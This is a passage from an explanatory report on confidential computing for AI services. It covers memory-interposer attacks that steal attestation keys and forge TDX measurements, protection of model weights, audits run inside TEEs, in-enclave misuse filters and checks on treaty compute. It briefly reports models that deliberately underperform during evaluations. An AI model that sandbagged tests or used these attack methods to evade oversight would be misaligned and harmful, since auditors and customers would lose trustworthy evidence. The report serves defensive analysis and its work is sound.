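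AMD sent out firmware fixes for BreakFAST 61 to 80 days after the report, depending on the processor, and for Fabricked after roughly three to four and a half months. Server makers still had to turn that firmware into BIOS updates for operators to install. Intel took at least four months to fix the migration flaw, counting from the end of Google's review.

Google had already protected its confidential VMs when Fabricked became public, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. A hostile operator would not install the fix, but the hospital can refuse a machine that lacks it by requiring a minimum TCB version. AMD published suitable minimums for Fabricked and, in its May 2026 bulletin, for BreakFAST. The Staleus bulletin gives none, but the Staleus fix came in the same firmware packages as the BreakFAST fix, so the BreakFAST minimum should exclude most machines that lack it.

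AMD published these minimums only when it disclosed the flaws, four to five and a half months after sending out the fixes. According to the project page for *BreakFAST* (2026), AMD and the researchers had agreed on the disclosure date. The delay gives honest operators time to update, but it leaves customers unaware that an older version is dangerous. The hospital can shorten its exposure by requiring new firmware within a few weeks of release, even if nobody has explained what it fixes.

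No policy can protect against a flaw before researchers find it. One of the processors that Schlüter and Shinde successfully attacked went on sale in November 2022, so its owners could probably have used the Staleus attack for three years before AMD had a fix. An update also can't retrieve records an operator has already copied.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key of an EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processor. Anyone with that secret could defeat version checks by signing reports for a firmware version the machine isn't running. The paper also describes an earlier attack that works even on up-to-date firmware. The host gives each VM tables describing its hardware, and these can contain code that the VM's kernel runs. The start-up measurement doesn't cover the tables, so a hostile host can insert code without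 changing the measurement.

More attacks on AMD's internal network seem likely. Giersfeld and colleagues trace theirs to a design in which the security processor uses its highest privileges even for requests that don't need them, and the hypervisor can move the addresses of internal components so that they overlap main memory. They consider patches for individual flaws a stopgap and call for changes to the architecture.

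## What can an attacker do who can touch the machine?

Unlike an intruder with a stolen password, the operator's technicians can open the server's case. The server's main memory sits on modules that plug into sockets on the motherboard. A *memory interposer* is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket, so everything the processor reads from or writes to that module passes through it. The H100's own memory is much harder to reach because it is inside the GPU's package.

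The processor encrypts a confidential VM's memory, so an interposer carries only ciphertext. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers used interposers to steal Intel attestation keys, read protected memory and forge measurements. They did this without breaking the cipher, by exploiting two weaknesses that Intel and AMD had accepted so that encryption could scale to a server's large memory.

### Repeated ciphertext

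Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is *deterministic*. Under the same key, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Identical data at two addresses produces different ciphertext because the address is part of the calculation.

Suppose a toy chip encrypts a number by multiplying it by 35, adding 11 times its memory address and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. The 35 and the 11 are secret. At address 7, a 4 becomes 23 and a 7 becomes 31. At address 8, a 7 becomes 42.

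An attacker who has watched a program store known digits at address 7 can write down the ciphertext for each digit, such as 31 for 7 and 23 for 4. If the program later stores a secret PIN there, one digit at a time, and the interposer records 31, 23, 31, 31, the attacker knows that the PIN is 7477 without needing the 35 or the 11.

A real chip encrypts 16-byte blocks with a cipher whose key nobody can feasibly recover, but the attacker can still build a dictionary. The dictionary works only for values the attacker can predict or has seen before, so it directly reveals little of the varied text in a patient's record. Cryptographic keys are a better target because many programs process them a few bits at a time, and each piece has only a few possible values.

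### Old data that still decrypts

Memory encryption on these servers also lacks *freshness*, a check that the data in memory is the latest version. In the toy chip, suppose address 7 holds a 1 if an employee may see patient records and a 0 if not. The chip stores the 1 as 15 and the 0 as 77. When the hospital withdraws the employee's permission, the program writes a 0 and the chip sends 77 to the memory module. If an interposer blocks that write, the module still holds 15. The chip later decrypts it to 1, so the employee still has access.

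This resembles rolling back a sealed file. Programs can protect their files with a counter, but they don't normally check whether their working memory is out of date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

Intel once had a stronger design in SGX for desktop and laptop chips, which varied the encryption on every write and detected replayed data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave this up on server chips to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The stronger design is slower because it has to fetch and check extra data whenever the processor uses memory. According to Sakurai, Intel has since discontinued the desktop version, partly because of its performance.

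Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing processors. A full repair therefore requires new chips, and Sakurai considers waiting for them unrealistic.

### Four interposers

Researchers have published at least four such attacks since the autumn of 2025:

| Attack | Memory type | Cost | What the device does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
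| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records traffic | Recovers an SGX signing key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Makes two addresses share one memory cell | Reads and changes SGX memory, falsifies AMD attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Recovers attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Turns on a victim's debug mode, forges TDX measurements |

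WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap uses the dictionary method. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* describes how the attack recovers the key of the quoting enclave, the program that signs Intel's reports.

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell (aliasing), which changes what the processor reads and lets an attacker copy ciphertext from one protected area to another, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. AMD and Intel had already introduced fixes for an earlier aliasing attack, but the Battering RAM device behaves normally during start-up and redirects addresses only after the attacker flips a switch (The Hacker News, 2025).

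### TEE.fail

Current servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to record. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed that a hobbyist could record it for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, a device that records digital signals. Previous work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs had argued that these attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

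The researchers' equipment could watch only one of the server's many memory channels, so they worked out which addresses used that channel and changed the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted there. They also had to force the processor to use main memory instead of its caches, and to control the timing of the protected program. A thief with physical access but no control of the server's software couldn't do this, but the server's operator has both.

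The attack mainly targeted the enclave that holds Intel's provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign TDX and SGX reports. A program that signs with such a key often first builds a table of publicly known values. It then takes a secret number a few bits at a time and fetches the table entry that those bits select. The interposer records the ciphertext of each table entry and of each entry the program fetches. The attacker matches them to learn the secret bits. One recorded signing operation was enough to recover an Intel attestation key.

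The machines were in the state that Intel labels "UpToDate". Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help here, because there is no newer version with a fix.

Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL while it ran inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 chips. The OpenSSL code was written so that its timing reveals nothing about the key, and the team had turned on AMD's ciphertext hiding. Neither defence helped, because the team used an interposer to record the ciphertext on its way to the memory module.

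The AMD keys belonged to software in the VM, not to the chip, so this result alone doesn't let an attacker forge AMD's reports. But TLS servers use keys of this type, and a stolen one makes the relay attack on attested TLS possible.

### What one stolen key is worth

The thief can forge a report without access to the hospital's machine. They can buy a suitable Intel server, extract its key at home and use the key to sign a report about any computer, even one with no TEE. The forged report can contain the developer's approved measurement, the latest firmware versions and the hospital's nonce. Its signature leads back to Intel's root certificate, as a genuine report's does.

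Chuang and colleagues tested their attack on dstack, the software framework behind Phala's TEE services. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work without any TEE protection, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. Only the VM's measured software ties the GPU's report to the processor's, and once an attacker can forge the processor's report, nothing ensures that this software is running. NVIDIA's GPU worked as designed, and the attack relied on Intel's key to forge the processor's report.

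An attacker with a forged attestation report could trick the hospital into sending its records to an ordinary machine, whose owner could read them. A key broker would also accept the forged report and release the key to the developer's weights.

The team also attacked two cryptocurrency systems. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator there could have stolen secrets and traded ahead of users undetected. In Secret Network, every participating machine holds the same master key in an enclave. Chuang and colleagues took one machine's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. They did not need to forge a report, so better protection for Intel's signing software would not have stopped them. Many AI servers similarly share one weight key, so an attacker can obtain it by compromising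 only the least guarded machine that holds it.

Intel can't revoke a stolen key until somebody discovers the theft, and a report forged with that key looks genuine. When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

### DDRop

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to do so, which an attentive customer might notice. DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues published in September 2026, interferes with DDR5 memory at full speed. The group includes researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, which sells confidential VMs. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. An attacker can install the device in minutes and, if they control the hypervisor and start-up firmware, do the rest in software.

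The device makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor, so the old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

On TDX, DDRop lets an attacker control the tables that determine which physical memory each VM can reach. Intel's TDX module keeps these tables encrypted and fills each new one with empty entries. Before a table is created, the attacker fills its memory with ciphertext that decrypts into entries of their choice. DDRop then discards the module's writes, so the attacker's entries stay in place. This step worked every time. The attacker's own VM could then reach any address in the machine's memory, including the TDX module's records about other VMs.

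In one of two tests using this access, De Meulemeester and colleagues turned on debug mode for a victim's VM. The attacker's VM has a different encryption key from the victim's, so anything it writes to the victim's settings decrypts to random noise. That noise has a 50% chance of setting the single bit that turns on debug mode, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The hypervisor can then read the victim's memory through Intel's own debugging functions and restore the original settings. Any report the hospital requests afterwards shows nothing unusual.

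In the other test, they forged a launch measurement. The attacker starts a VM containing a backdoor. Because the records about that VM use the attacker's own key, the attacker can write exact values to them instead of noise, and replaces the VM's measurement with that of the developer's approved release. When the hospital asks for a report, the TDX module signs the false measurement, and there is no leaked key to revoke.

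Intel offers an optional mode, *cryptographic integrity*, that adds a keyed checksum to data in memory. Intel (2025) recommended it on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors as extra protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode should stop an attacker from tampering with another VM's settings, because the checksum depends on the VM's key. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team demonstrated the debug attack only in the default mode.

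The forged measurement still works in the stronger mode, because the attacker's VM writes to its own records under its own key and the checksums match. A dishonest operator can therefore start the backdoored VM in place of the developer's and wait for the hospital to connect.

DDRop also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestation only on TDX. They have published the device's circuit designs and software. By October 2025, two people at the security company Fortanix had warned Intel of a potential attack in which an interposer replays old data.

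### Is physical attack out of scope?

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work, but say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel describes its server memory encryption as offering "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, and cites a 2021 paper in which it had already stated this limit. It didn't assign a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. For *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors but left its position unchanged.

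AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on aliasing. AMD did release updates in December 2025 for a flaw that let someone with physical access run code on its security processor, but its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls them "defense-in-depth" and still places the attack outside the threat model. AMD could fix that flaw with new firmware, whereas the weaknesses in memory encryption are in the silicon. Excluding those weaknesses therefore also spares both companies a repair they can't make on chips they have already sold.

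The researchers reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, and the provider always has physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker could get it:

- **Insiders.** Technicians, administrators and contractors work on the racks.
- **The supply chain.** Someone could plant an interposer, or swap in an altered memory module, before the server is in use.
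- **Compelled access.** A government or law enforcement agency could force the operator to let it in.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, agrees that physical access is exactly what the technology should protect against. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises all three chip vendors for not prominently stating that their protection excludes physical attacks. It also reports that more than a dozen other organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. The vendors also promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where hardware tampering is among the main threats.

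Rob Stubbs, a commenter on Schneier's post, considers the main benefits of confidential computing to be protection from malicious code on the same machine and evidence of what software is running. He argues that a processor can't easily protect a whole server from physical attack, and that customers who need that protection should look to *hardware security modules*, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. These modules are suitable for storing the key to a model's weights, but they can't run a large language model.

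The vendors documented the limit before these attacks appeared. But the Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 paper had listed monitoring of the memory bus as a threat within scope, so customers had good reason to expect more protection. Memory encryption still has some value against physical attackers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that it protects against someone who chills a memory module, removes it and reads it elsewhere.

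The exclusion of physical attacks matters more for the hospital than the vendors' bulletins suggest. Confidential computing can still protect its records from an intruder or administrator who works remotely, apart from the software flaws that researchers keep finding. It protects them much less well from the company that operates the machines, which owns the building, employs the technicians and can take as long as it likes.

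Developers can reduce the risk in software, though The Hacker News reports that this is likely to be expensive. Another comment on Schneier's post quotes a proposal to store a changing counter beside every 64 bits of secret data, so that the same secret never produces the same ciphertext twice. This would double the memory the secret takes up. It would defeat the dictionary method but not a dropped write, because the old data would still decrypt along with its old counter. Soldering the memory to the motherboard would make an interposer harder to fit, but a remote customer has no reasonable way to confirm that this has been done.

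### Proving who holds the machine

The other fix is to keep attackers away from the machine and give customers evidence of its location, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't include. The hospital in the running example may not know which cloud company the developer uses, and a dishonest developer could run the service on a server in its own office.

The proposals rely on each chip having its own identifier. The certificate for a stolen Intel key contains the identifier of the chip the key came from, and the thief can't alter that identifier without Intel's signature. Suppose a cloud company publishes a signed list of the chips in its data centres. If an attacker forges a report with a key from a second-hand server, the measurement and the nonce will look right, but the chip won't be on the list. The hospital can then reject the report even if nobody has discovered the theft. Checking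 the list also prevents the diversion attack on attested TLS if the compromised machine is outside the company's data centres.

Chuang and colleagues observed that several TEE services moved towards such checks after TEE.fail. Apple's ledger of approved Google hardware follows a similar principle. The main proposals differ in who signs the evidence.

The *versioned loaded endorsement key*, or VLEK, is a signing key that AMD ties to one cloud company. AMD derives the key from a secret that it manages for that company, and the company requests it for a particular machine. VLEK works only with SEV-SNP. AMD intends it for cloud providers, so a hospital with its own servers probably couldn't use it.

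Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, which Bronk and colleagues propose, are signed statements of who owns a machine. A service can also sign for the owner, but a statement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and the hospital has to obtain the signer's root certificate by some other route. A statement can remain usable after the machine is sold, but a factory reset of the machine's SGX identity gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old statement useless. The seller should do the reset before the machine leaves the building, because a buyer who plans to misuse the old statement has no reason to do it.

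Data Center Execution Assurance, a method from Rezabek and colleagues, adds evidence from the machine's trusted platform module (TPM), whose key the cloud company certifies. The TPM and Intel's processor both record how the confidential VM started. The verifier checks that the two records match and that the processor's report is tied to the TPM's signing key. An attacker therefore can't combine a report from a machine at home with TPM evidence from a rented one. If the customer rents a whole physical server, the method also checks the hypervisor.

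Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX. It doesn't currently work on AMD's chips, because SEV-SNP has no runtime measurement registers to compare with the TPM's records. Sakurai objects that a TPM brings its own weaknesses and adds a delay of about 550 milliseconds for a signed statement from a physical TPM, or about 300 from a virtual one. If the link to the TPM fails, the customer still has whatever protection the TEE gives by itself.

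TEE Anchor, Sakurai's cross-vendor design published in September 2026, lets any organisation issue ordinary certificates for the identifiers of its own chips, without a TPM. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip vendor. On TDX, verification takes about five milliseconds longer than checking the report alone, an increase of 36%.

TEE Anchor has a supply-chain gap because someone who handles a server before delivery could extract its key and use it after the cloud company has listed the machine. Sakurai suggests a factory reset on arrival, but leaves resettable identifiers to future work.

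A fifth approach relies less on the operator's word. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its methods include sending members to see machines in person and attaching radio tags that reveal tampering. A majority must approve each new entry. The process is slow and costly, and a visit only confirms where a machine was that day.

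### Relying on the operator's guards

At best, all of these schemes show that a machine belongs to a certain organisation or stands in a certain building. None detects an interposer. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines and leaves physical security to the organisation. Rezabek and colleagues count the data centre as part of the trusted computing base (TCB). They treat the cloud company as a neutral third party because they assume it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own customers.

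That assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company's policy. It is less reasonable for a technician who takes a bribe, since the technician doesn't bear the company's losses. It also doesn't cover a court order, because few customers would blame a company for obeying the law, and the order may forbid the company from telling them.

How much an ownership check helps therefore depends on whom the hospital fears. It stops the developer from passing off a server in its office as one in a guarded data centre, and it helps against strangers with stolen keys. It adds almost nothing against the operator, because it works only if the hospital relies on the operator's staff to guard the racks, which is the kind of reliance the hospital adopted confidential computing to avoid.

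The hospital also relies on those guards to protect more than the server it uses. If a cloud company lists 10,000 Intel machines and a technician extracts the key from any one of them, reports forged with that key will pass both the attestation check and the ownership check. Large cloud companies have strong physical security, and a technician who needs a few minutes alone with a server takes a greater risk than an administrator typing a command. The hospital could reduce its exposure by accepting only a few named chips, but its service would then stop whenever the operator moved it to other machines.

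## Can it also protect model weights and prove claims to auditors and governments?

The hardware protects the developer's weights as well as the hospital's records, since both are in the same confidential VM. A thief who copies the weights has the whole product permanently and can run it without the developer's safeguards, whereas reading the VM's memory for an hour exposes only that hour's records. Auditors and governments would use the hardware to get evidence of how a model behaves or what a data centre is computing, because developers don't want to hand over weights or users' prompts to provide it.

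### The program that unlocks the weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design for protecting both prompts and weights. The design treats the two protections separately, and a service can have either without the other. If a service protects only the weights, its operator may decrypt the hospital's records at the gateway before passing them into the TEE.

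The central component is a *loader*, the program that runs inside the TEE. It gets the key to the weights through attested key release, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It contains no secrets, because anyone could take it apart to find them. It also isn't tailored to one model, so the developer can release a new model without changing the loader, and reviewers don't have to start again.

The loader handles everyone's secrets unencrypted, so the developer needs to know that it won't send out the weights, and the hospital needs to know that it won't save the records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read the source code. They also warn against letting one party control the build unchecked, which a reproducible build would prevent. They advise starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries the loader needs, because a bug in any library could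 expose the weights. The machines that build the loader need protection too, since an intruder there could insert malicious code into the loader before anyone measures it.

The developer must also decide where to keep the decryption key:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's cloud, in the developer's account | Easiest to set up | The operator, or a thief with the developer's administrator login, can change who gets the key |
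| A machine the developer controls | The operator can't change the rules | The developer has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

The easiest option undoes much of the protection, because someone who takes over the developer's cloud account could edit one access rule and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

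### Which thieves it stops

As long as the chip's isolation holds, the design stops the operator's administrators, other customers on the same machine and an intruder who has taken over the host from reading the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar arrangement for running a proprietary model on someone else's machines, where the weights are readable only inside the measured software and the protected GPU session.

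In principle, the developer could install its model in the hospital's own server room without giving the hospital a usable copy. But the hospital would then operate the server and have unlimited time to attach a memory interposer, so a developer should be wary of doing this for any customer it doesn't trust.

A flaw in the serving code defeats the design even if the hardware works. An intruder who exploits a bug in the loader gains the loader's access to the decrypted weights. The November 2026 attack on NEAR AI used such a flaw.

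A customer can also copy a model by sending it many prompts and training a second model on the replies. The TEE doesn't prevent this, because it delivers those replies as intended. Some methods even recover part of the weights from a model's outputs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) list theft through prompts as a gap that their own TEE design leaves open. The usual defence is to look for suspicious patterns of use, which is harder when the developer can't read the prompts.

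The design also protects only the copy of the weights used to answer prompts. If the developer trained the model on ordinary machines, unencrypted copies may remain there or in backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying them once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a TEE from the start. A thief can still take the encrypted file and keep it in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.

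Competitors may not need the weights if they can learn how the developer made them. According to a 2026 report from RAND, an American research institute, this know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes it far harder to contain than a file.

### RAND's assessment and the laboratories' position

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at RAND, defined five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing for levels 4 and 5, where it is available, on three conditions:

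- The TEE resists physical attacks.
- The key to the weights originates in the TEE and stays there.
- The TEE runs only code that reviewers have audited and signed, and that code can't leak the weights.

Developers can meet the second and third conditions with enough engineering, but they can't buy server chips that meet the first, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

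RAND's newer advice is consistent with this. Its *Baseline Security Controls* lists a secure enclave among the ordinary precautions for any AI system. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to defend against the most advanced states. They would divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect those parts with *data diodes*, which let data through in only one direction, and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND says builders could start today with proven technology. But the facilities would have fixed software and few outside connections, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

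*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a non-profit task force, takes a similar approach. It would keep the weights in isolated sections of a network with no outside connection, and put a physical limit on how fast data can leave those sections. If the limit were 100 kilobytes per second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days, even if the thief controlled every program inside.

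A public service couldn't use a limit this low. If it sent a million tokens per second at about four bytes each, it would need four megabytes per second, and a thief using that connection could move the terabyte in three days. Thiergart and colleagues say their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output, and they mainly have in mind a laboratory that uses its models internally for research.

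They also find today's AI chips inadequate for level 5, partly because memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the processor's TEE. Current chips also have no defence against a *composition attack*, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to get data out.

Leading laboratories have said little in public about using TEEs for their own weights. In its post on the 2025 design, Anthropic called confidential inference "one component of our broader effort" to secure its models. In an older post, OpenAI proposed encrypting weights so that only authorised GPUs could decrypt them, and noted that confidential computing for GPUs was just reaching the market. Security leaders from both companies contributed to the March 2026 draft standard, though the draft says that contributing doesn't imply endorsement. Neither company appears to have announced that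 its best models now run only inside TEEs. In *Security*, an undated talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, the task force's lead estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 or getting solidly to level 3, with some perhaps starting on level 4. Laboratories don't publish their levels, so this is one informed person's guess.

### A private test with a signed result

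An auditor who wants to test the developer's model faces a stand-off. The developer won't hand over the weights, and the auditor won't hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, let both sides put their secrets into a TEE that neither controls:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
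2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation report of a TEE running a published software image. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the test program nor the model's code can tamper with the rest of the system.
4. The TEE releases one overall result and publishes a signed record in a transparency log.

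The signature covers

measurement of the image, hash(model), hash(test program), hash(questions), result

so nobody can later attach the result to another model or claim that it came from a harder test. Outsiders see only the hashes of the secret parts, however, and have to rely on the regulator's judgment that the questions were any good. The signature also can't show that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations.

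Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic conversation.

| | Enclave, four processor cores | Four cores without an enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
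| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, running a test in an enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. They report 21.7 times, but by their prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At these rates, a test of a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

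Most of the delay comes from running without a GPU. The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%, though it doubled the price because it needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to bring the overhead down to about five times. Later GPU benchmarks show performance losses from almost nothing to about 40%, which suggests that estimate was pessimistic.

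In the prototype, Amazon supplies the TEE and runs the cloud, so the developer and the auditor have to trust it in both roles. They could repeat the audit on other vendors' TEEs and let readers choose which signature to believe. But the weights and the questions would then enter each TEE, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

The developer also has a motive to cheat on its audit. With a stolen attestation key, it could sign a perfect score for a test that never ran. A regulator should insist that the audit run on machines outside the developer's control and accept signatures only from the chips in those machines.

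### One model for the audit, another for the customers

Suppose model A passes a test for dangerous biological advice, and the log records A's hash. The developer then serves customers model B, which is cheaper to run or less restrained, from an ordinary server. The audit record is still genuine, but it covers a model that those customers aren't using.

Schnabl and colleagues address this by attesting the serving machine too. A second TEE downloads the audit record and includes it in its own attestation. When the developer loads the weights, the TEE hashes them and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. For each answer, it then signs a statement that links the model, prompt, answer and audit result. If the hospital receives a dangerous answer, it can take that statement to the regulator as evidence.

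Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the developer would need a new audit for every update. For a company that updates its models every few weeks, these audits may be a bigger burden than the computation required.

The serving TEE must also measure the system prompt, filters and settings along with the weights, because all of these can change the model's answers. Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a badly designed hashing scheme could give two quite different models the same hash, even if the hash function is sound.

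Another weakness is that an optional step of the Cambridge protocol lets a developer audit a small model and serve a larger one, if a TEE certifies that the small model is a compressed copy. The certificate doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the uncompressed model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU, partly because of other differences in the setup. A model with more knowledge may also have more dangerous knowledge, so auditors should test the version that customers use.

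Standards bodies have begun to cover this kind of evidence. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, a specification from the European standards body ETSI combines confidential computing with verifiable records of a model's development and training. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public draft from an American research organisation, covers the integrity of model weights and how often a machine should repeat attestation. Tools for proving how a developer trained a model are less mature. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warns against using one such tool, AICert, in production as of August 2025.

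### Filtering prompts that nobody can read

A provider that can read prompts can look for people planning an attack or fraud, and its staff can review suspicious cases. If only the TEE can read the prompts, the provider can do neither, and criminals get the same privacy as the hospital.

Gloria Z proposes putting the checks inside the TEE. The approved software would run every prompt through a safety classifier, a program that looks for signs of misuse. It would send flagged conversations to a second private system, which would decide what to do under its own rules. The software could also check a user's age or permission without learning who they are, and publish summaries of usage that contain no prompts. Because the measurement covers the classifier, the developer can't secretly remove it. Users who read the source code can confirm that the classifier does nothing else with their prompts.

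She calls the choice between privacy and verification "perhaps a false dichotomy", and she seems right about a single dangerous request, because the filter can refuse it without telling anyone. The proposal is weaker against a person who splits a dangerous project into a hundred innocent-looking questions and spreads them over several accounts. A service like Apple's deletes each request and hides who sent it, so it cannot link the questions. Keeping a history inside the TEE would help, but it would create the store of private data that these services promise not to keep.

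False alarms are a problem too. If a service handles ten million prompts a day, a filter that wrongly flags one in a thousand will flag 10,000 harmless prompts daily. A hospital's notes on overdoses and poisonings are likely to be among them. If human reviewers read the flagged prompts, patients' records leave the TEE, but if only another model reads them, its mistakes may go uncorrected. The hospital can at least find out which option the developer chose by reading the measured software.

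Publishing the filter also lets attackers practise against their own copy until something gets through. The developer could keep the filter's weights secret, as it does the model's, and publish only their hash. Users would then know that the filter hadn't changed, but not what it looks for. A government could demand that it also flag political speech, and nobody outside would notice.

### Checking a state's computers

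Some proposals for international agreements would limit how much computing power a country may use to develop AI. Gloria Z wrote a post about checking compliance with such limits while she was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted such a treaty. The post doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Each country would declare what its data centres are running. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declarations are accurate and complete, and that the declared work follows the rules.

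TEEs could help with the first two tasks. An inspector could request attestation reports from a data centre, much as the hospital does, and confirm that its machines run approved software with the required filters and logs. The inspector wouldn't see any prompts. Outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

Attestation doesn't show that a declaration is complete. A report describes one confidential VM, and the operator's hypervisor can start a second, undeclared VM on the same machine. The first can't detect it. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator hides 1% of that capacity:

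10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

MIRI's draft treaty has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The hidden share would reach it in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, even though every report the inspector saw was genuine.

Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the declared jobs. If 1% of them were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. But the sample would never include undeclared jobs. To find those, inspectors would need other evidence, such as the building's power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and answering prompts. They could also challenge a GPU to immediately compute something from the weights it is supposed to hold, which it can't do in time if its memory contains something else. Counters inside the chip could measure its activity directly, but they can also reveal secrets from the work they measure.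 Gloria Z lists hidden computing among the problems with no settled solution.

A state that owns the machines is also a much harder adversary than a cloud company. The company wants to keep its customers and usually has no stake in whether the hospital's model passes an audit. Under a treaty, the state, the developer and the operator may all want to hide the same thing, so none of them has a reason to expose it. The state has no customers to lose and can give its engineers years with the hardware. They need to break only one chip to obtain a key that can sign false reports. Inspectors could limit the damage by accepting each listed chip's reports only for that chip's own work, but the state could then extract more keys.

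A state may also have influence over a chip vendor. Whoever controls the vendor's certificates can approve a false attestation key without opening a server. Gloria Z thinks a treaty that depends only on vendors based in one country would probably be unacceptable. She hopes that open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can inspect, will help, but concedes that manufacturing is still opaque. Inspectors also can't tell from an open design who kept a copy of the keys.

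## Who must be trusted in the end, and is that better than trusting the operator?

The hospital, like a treaty inspector, is poorly placed to find out who kept a copy of a chip's keys. Confidential computing lets the hospital rely less on the operator's administrators, but makes it depend on people it has never dealt with. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, says that a user would ideally trust only the application and the TEE, but in practice must also trust the hardware supplier. An AI service has at least two such suppliers, one for the processor and one for the GPU.

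### Everyone who could expose the records

| Party | What it could do, on purpose or by mistake | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
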